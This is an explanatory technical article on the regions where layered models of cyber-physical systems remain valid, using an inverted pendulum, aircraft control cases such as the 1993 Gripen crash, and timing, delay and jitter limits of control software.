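# Regions of operation of layered models in cyber-physical systems, and the risks of using machine learning outside them

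## What a layered model is and what it means for it to have a region of operation

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and control, usually in a feedback loop. Drones, power grids and factory lines are examples. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term around 2006, but *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) traces the idea to Norbert Wiener's work during the Second World War on anti-aircraft guns that aimed themselves.

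No single model covers a whole cyber-physical system, so engineers model it in levels, or layers. For a drone, one engineer describes the airframe with differential equations, a programmer writes the software in C, and another specialist models the radio link in terms of packets and delays. Each model holds only under certain conditions, which are called its region of operation. The airframe equations may hold only up to a certain speed, and the delay figures only while nobody else is using the channel. A system can leave a model's region of operation because the weather changes, or because one layer, working normally, creates conditions in which another layer's model fails. In *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a text sent to the US government in 2024, Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues warn that engineers often ignore these limits.

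### The layers of a drone

A layered model of a quadcopter hovering over one spot in a light wind has physics at the bottom: a body with mass, four rotors, and moving air. Engineers usually model this layer with differential equations, Newton's laws for a rigid body, which omit the bending of the arms and the turbulence the rotors create near the ground. Of the sensors that measure the motion, the most important for balance is the inertial measurement unit, a chip that measures rotation and acceleration. Engineers usually model its output as the true value plus random noise, which leaves out the chip's own mechanics. The chip contains a tiny mass with a resonance that Mertoguno and colleagues put between 10 and 30 kHz, and sound at the resonant frequency can shake the mass and cause false readings.

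No sensor supplies everything the controller needs, so a program called an estimator, often an extended Kalman filter, works out the rest. It predicts how the drone should have moved since the last reading, compares the prediction with the new reading and corrects its estimate by a weighted part of the difference. It approximates the curved equations of flight by straight lines around the current estimate, so it omits curvature that would matter in a violent tumble. The control law then turns the gap between the desired and estimated positions into motor commands. Simple versions assume the motors can deliver any thrust the formula yields, but real motors have a maximum. Filters and robust controllers usually cope with small disturbances, as Mertoguno and colleagues observe, but in a strong gust the aircraft may become unstable while every program runs correctly. Other combinations of physical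 and computing stability are also possible.

The next layer is the control program, the control law written in a language such as C, which the drone's computer runs repeatedly. The time between two runs is the control period; typical rates are between 1 and 500 runs a second. As a model of what the computer will do, a C program is extremely accurate about values but leaves out timing. The processor's own model, the instruction set, specifies the result of every instruction but not how long it takes, and modern chips vary that time considerably to run faster. Two processors can therefore execute the same flight-control code correctly and still make an aircraft behave differently. For this reason, regulators certify the implementation, including the chips, and Lee describes manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus stockpiling enough microprocessors for an aircraft's whole production run, perhaps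 50 years.

A radio link connects the drone to its operator on the ground. Designers may model the link as a channel with a fixed delay, which omits lost packets and unpredictable delays. A simple model of the operator's role is a list of modes and the commands each one permits. Mertoguno and colleagues give the example of a ship whose steaming mode does not include the command to drop anchor, so the crew cannot give it while the ship is moving fast. Such a list omits the operator's attention, so it is the same whether the operator is alert or looking at the wrong screen.

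These parts fall into five layers: physics, estimation and control, software and timing, network, and supervision. The borders between layers are a matter of convention, but recombining the models is harder than it looks. A typical differential equation is deterministic, meaning that given inputs lead to exactly one behaviour, and so is a C program that runs as a single sequence of commands. Lee shows that the combination is generally not deterministic, because the drone's motion depends on when each command arrives and the program does not specify that timing.

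### The thing, the model and the modelling paradigm

Lee distinguishes three concepts that engineers easily confuse: the thing being modelled, the model, and the modelling paradigm, which is the body of theory that gives the model its meaning. For a weight on a spring, the model is a differential equation and the paradigm is calculus. For software, the thing is an electrical machine, the model is a C program, and the paradigm is the theory of programs as sequences of commands. The paradigm limits what a model can express, which is why the control program leaves out timing. Even a more careful programmer could add it only by going outside C, for example by setting a hardware timer whose effect appears nowhere in the language.

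Scientists and engineers use models in opposite ways. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that if Boyle's law gave the wrong pressure for a gas under compression, people would blame the law, not the gas. When a circuit doesn't match its specification, however, engineers discard the circuit and keep the specification.

A drone's stack of models mixes the two uses. A processor that departs from its instruction set is faulty, but when a gust of wind departs from the turbulence model, the fault is in the model. At the edge of a region, designers can sometimes change the thing until it fits the model. Lee wants to do this with processors, by building chips whose timing a programmer can control. Designers can't change the weather, so they can only find out where the turbulence model stops working.

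The same distinction implies that "the system is stable" is a statement about a model. Lee calls this the Kopetz principle, after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, from whom he learned it, and also applies it to determinism, timeliness, reliability and safety. A proof of stability is about an equation. We can infer from the proof that the drone will stay up, but this inference is only as good as the match between the equation and the drone, which Lee (2018) noted in a set of slides "is always approximate".

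Proofs about software are limited in the same way. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a mathematical proof that its source code meets its specification, but Mertoguno and colleagues caution that this proof alone does not guarantee how the binary code will run on a given chip. Such proofs are still useful, and engineers add a margin to them. Lee requires a designer to show that a feedback loop is stable in the model and remains stable when the parameters vary within reason.

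### Defining the region

In his book on the subject, which egdaylight quotes in a blog post, Lee writes that scientists and engineers alike assume the target is "operating within some regime of applicability of the model". Mertoguno and colleagues use the phrase "region of operation" and do not define it. A usable definition has to cover the state of the system (for the drone, its position, tilt and speeds), the inputs it receives, the disturbances acting on it, and the timings, such as the control period and any delays. Write these as x, u, w and τ. Let y(t) be the behaviour of the real system and ŷ(t) the model's prediction of it. For a tolerated error ε and a prediction time H, the region of operation is then

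R = { (x, u, w, τ) : |y(t) − ŷ(t)| ≤ ε for every t from 0 to H }.

The model's purpose determines the choice of y, ε and H. "Valid up to 10 metres per second" is therefore incomplete without stating what the model is meant to predict, how closely, and how far ahead. A stricter tolerance or a longer prediction time can never enlarge the region. For some systems, H is short whatever the model. The abstract of Lee's talk *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*, on CPS-VO, lists chaos, the rapid growth of tiny initial differences, among the limits that no modelling technique can overcome.

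Because the definition includes the model's purpose, a model can be valid for one use and invalid for another in the same air at the same speed. A model that treats the drone as a point moving at constant speed may be adequate for estimating whether the battery will last to the next landing site, but it is useless for keeping the drone level, since a point has no tilt. Philosophers of science make the same observation about models generally. Winsberg and Harvard's *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* examines the consequences of using models that are not "adequate for purpose", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that even a scale model, such as a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, is faithful only in some respects. Lee accordingly asks whether a model is useful rather than whether it is true.

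A more detailed model does not necessarily have a larger region of operation. Physicists can model a collision between two rigid objects in detail, including the plastic deformation at the point of contact and the sound waves that travel through the material. Lee argues that the parameters of such a model are so uncertain that a much simpler one may predict the outcome just as well, and it is easier to use in a large system.

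A model can be accurate even when the system is unsafe. For example, a drone model can be well inside its region of operation while it correctly predicts that the drone is about to hit the ground. The states from which some controller could still prevent the crash are a different set from the model's region of operation.

The definition is hard to apply because it compares the model with the real system, and nobody knows in advance how the real system will behave in every state and every wind. Engineers find the boundary of the region by testing, which covers a limited number of cases, or by comparing the model with a more detailed one, which has its own region of operation. Some propose recording the result alongside the model in a "validity frame".

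### The 2024 claim and where it comes from

NITRD's *Request for Information on a National Plan for Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience* (2024) prompted the text by Mertoguno and colleagues. NITRD is the US government's programme for coordinating research on networking and information technology. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had recommended a national research plan that February, and in September NITRD invited the public to help shape it. The request emphasised how systems recover and adapt, including adaptation to "operating conditions far exceeding design specifications", which is close to the question of what happens outside a region of operation.

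J. Sukarno Mertoguno, of Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, replied together with Gregory Briskin, Jason Li and Kyung Kwak of the company Trusted Science and Technology. Their response is one of twenty that NITRD posted, with a notice that none of them represents the government's views. They seem to have sent in a book chapter that they had already written. The response is thirty pages long, although the request set a limit of ten. It has the heading "Chapter 1" and cites web pages that they last opened in September 2023, a year before the request appeared. Most of it surveys attacks on cyber-physical systems and defences against them, including some defences that they helped to develop. They present their advice on machine learning as lessons learned.

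Models have an inherent region of operation, and so do the analyses and controllers that people build on them. Specialists know this about the models of their own discipline, but people often ignore it in real projects, especially in cyber-physical systems, which combine models of many layers whose interactions get too little attention. Machine learning makes these regions more relevant, because someone has to decide where and when it could help analyse the system, or even take over some of the control, without upsetting physical or computing stability.

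Lee's remark about regimes of applicability fits the statement that the disciplines know their own limits. The statement that practitioners often ignore those limits is the judgement of four people who work in the field. Mertoguno and colleagues offer no survey, set of accidents or citation for it, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. They do give a reason for their claim about machine learning. Later in the chapter, when discussing neural networks that watch a system for anomalies, they say there is no practical, assured way to establish that such a network covers every case that can arise in operation. The same difficulty plausibly applies to a network that issues commands. An engineer can read many of a control law's assumptions from its equations, but the limits of a learned component depend on its training data and cannot be read from the finished network.

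### A pendulum to calculate with

A drone has too many variables for calculation by hand. An inverted pendulum has far fewer and needs most of the same layers. It is a rod that a motor at its lower end has to keep upright, much as a person balances a broom on one palm. Suppose the rod is 1 metre long and practically weightless, with a mass of 1 kg at its tip. The model is

θ'' = 9.81 sin θ + u.

Here θ is the tilt away from upright in radians, θ'' is the angular acceleration, and u is the motor's torque, which is limited to 2 newton-metres (N·m) in either direction. Mass and length do not appear because both equal one. The term 9.81 sin θ is the effect of gravity, which pulls the rod further in the direction it leans. The figures are illustrative.

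The state consists of the tilt and its rate of change. A sensor measures the tilt, an estimator works out the rate of change, a control law computes u, and a program applies it once every control period. The equation omits friction in the bearing, any bending of the rod, and the short time the motor needs to build up torque. A little friction hardly affects a prediction of whether the rod will fall within the next second. But if the rod has fallen and is swinging below the motor with the power off, the equation wrongly predicts that it will never come to rest, because friction is omitted.

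The torque limit is the reason for choosing this example. Gravity's torque on the rod grows as the rod tilts from upright to horizontal, but the motor's maximum torque stays the same. So from a large enough tilt, no control law can push a resting rod straight back up, whether an engineer derived it from the equation or a neural network learned it by trial and error.

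## Where the model of the physics and its controller stop working

Gravity's torque on the tilted rod is 9.81 sin θ N·m, so a motor with a maximum of 2 N·m can hold a resting rod only up to a tilt of 0.205 rad, or 11.8°. If the rod is moving, whether the motor can hold it also depends on its speed, and the equation containing sin θ becomes awkward to solve. Control engineers usually start by replacing such an equation with a simpler one.

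### Linearisation

To linearise a model is to replace each curve in it by its tangent at a chosen operating point. At upright, the tangent to sin θ is θ itself, and the pendulum's equation becomes

θ'' = 9.81 θ + u.

Linear equations can be solved completely, and many design methods exist for them, but the error of a linear approximation grows with distance from the operating point. For the pendulum, the error is 0.7% at a tilt of 0.204 rad, 4% at 0.5 rad (29°) and 19% at 1 rad (57°).

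Whether this error matters depends on the motor's torque. For the 2 N·m motor, the linear model predicts that the motor can hold the rod up to a tilt of 2/9.81 = 0.204 rad (11.7°), almost the same limit as the full equation gives. For an 8 N·m motor (an illustrative figure), the linear model gives 47° and the full equation 55°. A motor stronger than 9.81 N·m could lift the rod from horizontal, but the linear model would still predict a limit. The error is on the safe side here because the linear model overestimates gravity's torque, but it may not be in other systems.

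### Saturation and the recoverable set

An actuator saturates when the controller asks for more than it can deliver. To find out what saturation costs, let p = √9.81 = 3.13 per second, the rate at which a small tilt grows when the motor is off, and combine tilt and speed into one number, z = θ + θ'/p. Then

z' = θ' + (9.81 θ + u)/p = pz + u/p.

Suppose z is positive. The most the motor can do is to apply u = −2, which gives z' = pz − 2/p. This is negative only if z is below 2/p² = 2/9.81 = 0.204. Above that value z grows whatever the motor does, and the rod falls. Below it, full torque brings z down to zero. What then remains of the motion is w = θ − θ'/p, which dies away without help, so the rod comes to rest upright. The same holds on the other side, and the condition for recovery is

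|θ + θ'/3.13| < 0.204.

The states that satisfy it form the recoverable set, from which some permitted control action can still bring the system back. Textbooks call this the null controllable region. On a graph of speed against tilt, it is a diagonal strip. A rod at rest is recoverable up to a tilt of 11.7°, and an upright rod is recoverable if it is moving at less than 0.64 rad/s (37° per second). A rod tilted by 29° is recoverable only if it is already swinging back at between 0.93 and 2.20 rad/s. If it is slower, it never reaches upright, and if it is faster, it falls over on the other side. The linearisation causes a small error at that tilt, where the full equation gives limits of 0.90 and 2.19 rad/s. For a rod at rest at the boundary, however, sin θ differs from θ by less than 1%, so the limit there comes from the motor.

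A motor too weak to lift a fallen rod directly could still raise it by swinging it back and forth below the pivot. The calculation does not count this as recovery because, for most of the machines that the pendulum represents, the fall itself is the accident.

Stein (2003), in a lecture first given in 1989, points out that no controller can stabilise an unstable system from every starting state if the system's actuators are limited. If the system starts far enough along its unstable direction, it diverges too strongly for the actuators to counteract. This is true whether the limit is on how hard an actuator pushes or how fast it moves.

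### One controller and its region of attraction

The recoverable set describes what the best possible control could achieve. The states from which one particular controller brings the system back are its region of attraction, which can be smaller. Take the controller

u = −25.81 θ − 8 θ'.

Substituting the controller's formula into the linear model gives θ'' = −16 θ − 8 θ'. The characteristic equation s² + 8s + 16 = 0 has two equal roots, which engineers call the closed-loop poles, at −4, so small tilts die away within about a second. But for a rod at rest, the formula gives a torque above 2 N·m when the tilt exceeds 0.0775 rad (4.4°). Between 4.4° and 11.7°, the motor delivers less torque than the design assumed, and the poles no longer describe the motion.

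The controller nevertheless recovers the rod. Rewriting it in terms of z and w shows why:

u = −25.43 z − 0.38 w.

It responds almost entirely to z, the part of the motion that runs away. The proof has three steps.

1. The other part obeys w' = −pw − u/p. Because u never exceeds 2 N·m, w shrinks whenever it is larger than 0.204, whatever the controller does.
2. Inside the strip, z shrinks whenever |z| is more than 0.024 times |w|. If the motor is saturated there, it is pushing the right way with full torque, which is enough anywhere in the strip. If it is not saturated, the formula still asks for more than gravity's share.
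3. Both numbers therefore become small, the demand falls to about 0.2 N·m, and the poles at −4 describe the motion again.

The argument fails only if |w| exceeds 8.46 rad, which inside the strip requires a tilt of more than half a turn. So for realistic tilts, the linear model's region of attraction is the whole recoverable set.

Other gains do worse. For a faster response, a designer might put both poles at −20, which gives u = −409.81 θ − 40 θ'. Suppose the rod is 0.1 rad (5.7°) to the left and swinging back towards upright at 0.94 rad/s. It needs braking at once, and the slower controller applies full torque against the motion. In the faster controller, the tilt term outweighs the speed term, so it applies full torque in the direction of motion. The rod leaves the recoverable set within a hundredth of a second.

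The pendulum belongs to a well-studied class, two-state linear systems with one stable and one unstable pole. *Attraction Region of Planar Linear Systems with One Unstable Pole* (Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues, 2006) proves that under saturated linear feedback the region of attraction either extends without bound or lies inside a limit cycle, a closed path that the motion repeats, and gives a condition that determines which. *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, by the same group, proposes a simple nonlinear controller whose region of attraction is always the whole recoverable set and which lets the designer choose how the system behaves near its target. These results are exact because the system has only two states, whereas a rigid drone has twelve, not counting those of its motors.

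### Disturbances, fast dynamics and wrong estimates

The figure of 0.204 rad is based on the assumptions that nothing pushes the rod, that torque appears instantly and that the controller receives the true state. Relaxing any one of them shrinks the set.

Suppose a steady wind pushes the rod outwards with 0.5 N·m (again an illustrative figure). That leaves only 1.5 N·m to oppose gravity, and the limit for a resting rod drops from 11.7° to 8.8°. A wind of 2 N·m or more leaves no torque for recovery. A short blow matters because of the speed it gives the rod. If it sets the upright rod moving at more than 0.64 rad/s, the controller cannot recover, however brief the blow. Engineers therefore have to state the largest disturbance their design allows for, and Stein requires them to verify that the worst one cannot drive the system out of its region of attraction.

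The motor also needs time to build up torque. If the torque starts at zero and approaches its commanded value with a time constant τ, the limit for a resting rod becomes 0.204/(1 + pτ) rad. For example, a time constant of 50 milliseconds gives a limit of 0.176 rad (10.1°). If the time constant is above 0.31 seconds, the controller cannot keep the rod upright even from the smallest tilt.

Real machines contain many such fast effects, including bending structures and hydraulic valves, and beyond some frequency no model predicts them well. Stein calls that frequency the available bandwidth. It is a property of the hardware, and it limits every controller through a law that Hendrik Bode discovered. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance of frequency ω, so that values below 1 are an improvement. For a system with one unstable pole p,

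∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = πp, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards.

Because the right-hand side is positive, feedback must amplify disturbances at some frequencies by more than it suppresses them at others. If the loop can act only up to the available bandwidth Ω, all of the amplification must occur below Ω. Even if the designer spreads it evenly over those frequencies, disturbances grow by a factor of e^(πp/Ω), which is 1.37 at Ω = 10p and 2.19 at Ω = 4p. Stein's rule of thumb is a bandwidth of at least ten times the unstable pole, or about 31 rad/s for the pendulum.

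The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, did not meet this rule. Its unstable pole was as fast as 6 rad/s in some flight conditions, which Stein compares to balancing a stick one foot long. Its fuselage began to bend at about 40 rad/s, and its computers, sampling 80 times a second, could pass signals faithfully only up to 30 or 40 rad/s. Several teams designed controllers with automated tools that did not display the limit, and discovered it late. Phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. Military specifications required 45°, but Stein calculated that only about 35° was attainable. The X-29 flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident, so a thin margin does not always lead to an accident. But a model that left out the bending would have predicted performance that no controller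 could achieve.

Estimators also work only within a region. An extended Kalman filter linearises the model around its latest estimate, so a badly wrong estimate gives it the wrong linear model. Suppose the estimated tilt is 60° when the rod is nearly upright. The slope of gravity's torque at 60° is half its value at upright, so the filter calculates that errors grow at 2.2 per second when they actually grow at 3.1. It therefore underestimates its uncertainty, gives new readings too little weight, and corrects the error too slowly. On the pendulum, a direct measurement of tilt soon corrects the estimate, but a drone that has to infer its tilt from rotation and acceleration has less protection. Smaller errors also matter because the controller acts on the estimate. When the rod is upright and still, an error of 0.25 rad/s in the estimated speed is enough to make the pendulum's controller command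 full torque.

### Estimating the region when there is no formula

For most systems, nobody can write down the region of attraction. The oldest way to estimate it uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves, much as energy falls in a system with friction. The states with V below some value γ form a level set. If V falls throughout that set, every motion that starts inside stays inside and ends at the target, so the set must be part of the region of attraction.

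For the pendulum with its controller, V = 16θ² + θ'² works as a Lyapunov function. While the motor is not saturated, V' = −16θ'², which is negative except at instants when the rod is still. The largest level set that avoids saturation is an ellipse that reaches 2.8° for a rod at rest. Even when the motor is saturated, V cannot rise until the tilt passes 4.4°, so a larger ellipse is also safe. The rod still recovers between 4.4° and the true limit of 11.7°, but V rises for a while in some of those motions, so the proof does not cover them. Lyapunov estimates of the safe region err toward being too small because a controller can work where the proof fails. The true region here is also a long diagonal strip, which an ellipse cannot fill.

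A better-shaped V gives a larger estimate, and sum-of-squares optimisation lets a computer search for one. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials obviously never is, and a computer can check for that form efficiently. The search looks for V and a multiplier s, itself a sum of squares, such that

s·(V − γ) − V' is a sum of squares.

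Inside the level set, V − γ is negative or zero, so V' cannot be positive, and a small extra term makes V strictly decrease. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) demonstrates the method on a two-state oscillator whose region of attraction has a distorted boundary, and the final estimate nearly matches that boundary. It is still an inner estimate, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, and because the designer has to fix the degree of V in advance.

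Computing time rises steeply with the number of states. Because V and s multiply each other, the computer has to solve a sequence of simpler problems, each of which grows with the number of terms in the polynomials. Olucak and Cunis (2026) timed a new solver on robot arms with more and more joints in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm*, using a desktop computer and a good starting guess. The table compares this solver with coordinate descent, the established method, which adjusts one group of unknowns at a time.

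| States | Unknowns in the optimisation | New solver | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 248 | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| 12 | 8,544 | 29 s | 42 s |
| 24 | 106,728 | 1 h 37 min | 10 h 11 min |

Even with the faster method, computing time grew almost 30,000-fold when the number of states grew sixfold. The faster method took 52.5 seconds on a seven-state model of the F/A-18 fighter, while coordinate descent had not converged after 100 rounds. These times make the faster method practical for a model of moderate size. However, the certificates for the arms apply to quadratic approximations of their motion, because the method requires polynomials and a jointed arm's equations contain sines and cosines. The approximation has its own region of operation, which the optimisation does not check.

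Reachability analysis works backwards in time from a small safe set around the target to find every state from which some permitted control can reach that set. It can therefore estimate the recoverable set as well as the region of a single controller. With a finite time horizon, the result is an inner estimate because it omits states that need longer. If the pendulum's motor has one second to bring z to zero, the limit for a rod at rest is 11.2°; with half a second, it is 9.2°. The most direct method divides the state space into a grid and must round inwards between grid points to keep the result an inner estimate. With 100 points per state variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 points and a twelve-state drone needs 10²⁴, which no computer can store. Polynomial methods avoid the grid, and Olucak and Cunis used them to compute inner estimates for a two-state and a four-state system in under a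 minute each.

### Gain scheduling

An aircraft's controls act more strongly at high speed than at low speed, so a controller tuned for one may be sluggish or unstable at the other. Engineers usually handle this with gain scheduling. They linearise the aircraft model at many trim conditions, which are steady states such as level flight at a given speed and height, and design a set of gains for each. The flight computer then switches or blends between these sets as speed and height change.

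The result is a set of regions of different sizes. Holding the rod at 45° takes 6.9 N·m of the illustrative motor's 8 N·m, which leaves little for corrections. According to the linear model at 45°, the rod can tilt only another 9° outwards before the motor can no longer bring it back, compared with 47° to either side of upright. A stable pole at every trim condition shows that each region exists, but not how wide it is. The regions must also overlap, and the aircraft must move between them slowly enough for the gains to keep up, but analysis at fixed trim conditions checks neither requirement.

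Engineers fill the gaps with large numbers of simulated flights from random starting conditions. These simulations can still miss nonlinear effects, particularly beyond stall, according to *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021). In the best-known case, the F/A-18 with its original control law could enter an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf, which validation had not revealed. Several aircraft crashed before engineers redesigned the law (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*). The journal version (2011) supplements the usual linear checks by comparing the regions of attraction of the old and new laws. Because the dangerous motion was already known, this analysis does not establish that the method would have found the fault in time.

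### The Gripen crash of 1993

On 8 August 1993, a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable without its computers, crashed during a flying display over central Stockholm. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, most of them slight. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), found that only a map display had broken, and that it played no part in the crash.

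The pilot was coming out of a slow, steep turn at about 300 km/h and 270 metres. He had exceeded the display's limit on angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. Above that limit an automatic roll trim disconnects by design, so he had to keep the stick slightly to the right to hold the turn. When he rolled level with much the same movement as in rehearsal, the stick briefly reached its stop, and the aircraft rolled faster than he expected. He corrected to the left and forwards. The control surfaces were moving as fast as their hydraulics allowed, and the aircraft's response fell further behind the stick. Each correction arrived late and made the next swing larger, a pattern known as pilot-induced oscillation. Then he pulled back just as the stabilising program was commanding the surfaces in the same direction, and the nose rose so sharply that the surfaces could not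 stop it. He lost control about 2.5 seconds after starting the roll.

A limit on speed does this damage by adding lag. A surface that cannot keep up with a smoothly oscillating command traces a triangular wave behind it. From the geometry of the two waves, a command whose rate peaks at 2.2 times the surface's maximum produces a lag of 45°. This uses up the whole phase margin of a typical aircraft like the Gripen, which Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, give as 45°. Small stick movements do not reduce the margin, so tests that use only small movements cannot reveal the problem. In a simulation of the X-29 with rate limits, Stein also found that the aircraft followed small commands normally but diverged when they became slightly larger.

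The controller stabilised the aircraft as long as the control surfaces could follow its commands. SHK nevertheless found the cause in the control system, because it let the pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver. The developers knew that the aircraft could be made to stall in this way, but judged the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would fly like that. SHK considered this judgement reasonable, but thought that what the developers already knew about rate limits called for deeper analysis. Part of the evidence came from simulators, and in Saab's comparison of landings every test pilot moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air. The aircraft had a warning light for rate limiting, but it lit up only after control was lost, because the developers had added a general delay of about a second to prevent false alarms.

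SHK describes a "cliff-effect" in which the Gripen behaves normally right up to the edge and then becomes uncontrollable without warning. Saab responded by keeping the commands inside the region. FlightGlobal reported that new software contained eleven filters that limit stick movements when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed. According to SHK, such protection always reduces performance somewhat, because a limiter that prevents the pilot from crossing the edge also stops the pilot before reaching it.

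## Where the models of software, timing and networks stop working

The pendulum calculations so far assume that an ideal computer runs the controller u = −25.81 θ − 8 θ'. It reads the tilt and speed continuously, calculates the torque instantly and with unlimited precision, and never loses a reading or a command. Designers who allow for a digital computer often drop only the assumption of continuous operation, and assume instead that the program runs at exactly equal intervals. Real computers start late, take varying amounts of time to do the same calculation, round numbers and lose messages. A controller designed for an ideal computer can tolerate these faults only within limits, which we can calculate for the pendulum.

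### What a program leaves out

A C program specifies values but not timing, and *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses an example to show how hard timing is to add. Suppose a computer has to send a command 42 ms after a sensor reading. No machine can do this exactly, so the requirement needs a clock and a tolerance, say 42,000 ticks of a microsecond clock, give or take 100. Even that is hard to achieve on a modern processor, so engineers usually require a response within 42 ms instead. A fast enough computer meets this deadline easily, but responses after 1 ms and 41 ms then count as equally correct, even though the physical system receives the command 40 ms later in the second case.

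Deadlines do not determine the order of events. If one task must switch a motor on within 21 ms and another must switch it off within 42 ms, the second task may still run first. Real-time operating systems choose which task runs next mainly by priority, and Lee objects that any execution that obeys the priorities counts as correct.

Many programmers do little about irregular timing. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers in open-source robot software. The most common type was the PID controller, which bases its command on the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. These controllers often measured the time since their last run, but the study found none that limited the effect of irregular intervals on the rate of change. It also found no tests of how a controller's output behaves over time. The sample is open-source code, so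 it is weak evidence about certified aircraft software.

### Worst-case execution time

To guarantee that a program meets its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor. This time depends on the path through the program and on the state of the hardware. For example, a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, and takes much longer when the data it needs is not there. Interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause the program and respond to a device, add further delays.

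A safe bound on execution time assumes that every loop runs its maximum number of times, every memory access misses the cache, and interrupts are few or absent. The bound is usually far above the typical time. It is valid only for one program on one chip, and only while interrupts remain as rare as assumed. According to Lee, designers of safety-critical systems disable caches and interrupts, forbid multitasking, and use processors orders of magnitude faster than the task needs.

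Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem in every run. The time this takes can vary with the problem, so the controller needs an artificial limit on the solver's running time. Chur and colleagues found 21 model predictive controllers, and only one set such a limit.

Lee's PRET project, which began at Berkeley in 2007, demonstrated that processors can have predictable timing. Its chips take instructions from several programs in turn, so that instructions from the same program don't delay each other. Software controls what the fast memory contains, interrupts have at most a bounded effect on time-critical programs, and extra instructions let the programmer control timing. The first version was about as large as comparable processors and did more total work than a conventional one, provided that four programs were always ready to run. If a program behaves identically on two such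 chips, including in its timing, a manufacturer could certify the software and replace the chip later. Lee presents PRET as proof that such chips can be built, and he predicted that they would become widespread.

### Delay

A delay of T seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω by ωT radians. The loop becomes unstable when this shift reaches the phase margin at the crossover frequency, where a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. The longest constant delay the loop tolerates, its delay margin, is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency.

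For the pendulum and its controller, one trip around the loop multiplies a signal by (8s + 25.81)/(s² − 9.81), where s = iω for a wave of frequency ω. Its size is 1 when

64ω² + 25.81² = (ω² + 9.81)²,

which gives a crossover frequency of 7.40 rad/s. The phase margin is arctan(8 × 7.40/25.81) = 66.4°, or 1.16 rad, and the delay margin is

1.16/7.40 = 0.157 s.

The faster controller, with both poles at −20, has a larger phase margin (76°), but its crossover frequency is 41 rad/s, so it fails at a delay of only 0.032 s. A designer who compared only the phase margins would choose the wrong controller for a slow computer.

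Running the program at intervals also causes delay. The motor holds each command until the next run, so the command is half a control period old on average. If computing takes no time, the pendulum's loop is stable up to a control period of 0.264 s. If each command takes effect one period after the measurement it is based on, the limit falls to 0.104 s. The average delay is then one and a half periods, or 0.156 s, which is almost equal to the delay margin. Many designers accept the extra period to turn varying computing times into one constant delay. They apply every command at a fixed moment, even if the program finishes early.

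A single late start has a different effect. While the motor is off, the unstable part of the motion, z, grows by a factor of e^(pτ) in τ seconds, with p = 3.13 per second as before. For the motor still to be strong enough when control begins, a rod at rest must start at a tilt below

0.204·e^(−pτ) rad.

If control starts 0.2 s late, the largest recoverable tilt drops from 11.7° to 6.2° (0.109 rad). A constant delay of 0.2 s exceeds the delay margin, so every correction comes too late and the rod falls from even the smallest tilt. Solving the formula for τ gives the tolerable control loss, which is how long the system can go without correct control and still be recovered.

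### Jitter

Jitter is variation in the control period. A program that estimates speed by dividing the change in tilt by the nominal period gets a result 10% too high if the interval was 10% too long. In *On the Effect of Sampling-Time Jitter*, Schwarzmann and Käser (2025) calculate that if every interval is 10% too long, a PID controller's response to the rate of change becomes 10% stronger and its response to the accumulated error roughly 10% weaker. Changes of this size are the basis for a rule of thumb that up to 10% jitter is acceptable.

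That calculation assumes that all the intervals are wrong by the same amount. Schwarzmann and Lunze (2026), in *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter*, simulated a lightly damped oscillator with a nominal control period of 0.1 s and a controller designed without regard to jitter. The loop was stable when every interval was 15% too long or every interval was 15% too short, but it diverged when long and short intervals alternated. Each interval multiplies the state of the loop by a matrix that depends on the interval's length. Applying either matrix repeatedly makes the state shrink in the long run, but alternating between them can make it grow.

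Checking constant intervals is therefore not enough, and checking every possible sequence individually is impossible. Schwarzmann and Lunze separate the effect of jitter from the nominal behaviour and calculate δ, the largest this effect can be within a given jitter bound. They multiply δ by the most that the rest of the loop can amplify a signal entering at that point. If the product is below 1, the loop is stable for every sequence of intervals within the bound. The product was 84 for the controller that diverged. A redesigned controller with a product of 0.90 responded similarly without jitter, and the test guarantees its stability for jitter of up to 22%. The test is conservative, since a search over repeating patterns first found instability at 41.5%. It covers only jitter, so including errors in the physical model would require a joint analysis.

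Jitter can do harm well before it makes a control loop unstable. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) describes measurements on CleanFlight, a standard flight-control program for drones, whose scheduler gives no timing guarantees. The resulting jitter worsened the drone's response time and energy efficiency.

### Missed deadlines and lost messages

A control program that is still running at the end of its period has usually missed its deadline. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) cites surveys of industrial practitioners that confirm such misses happen, and notes that real systems often tolerate them. Engineers describe how many misses are tolerable with an "m out of k" guarantee, which means that at least m of any k consecutive runs finish on time.

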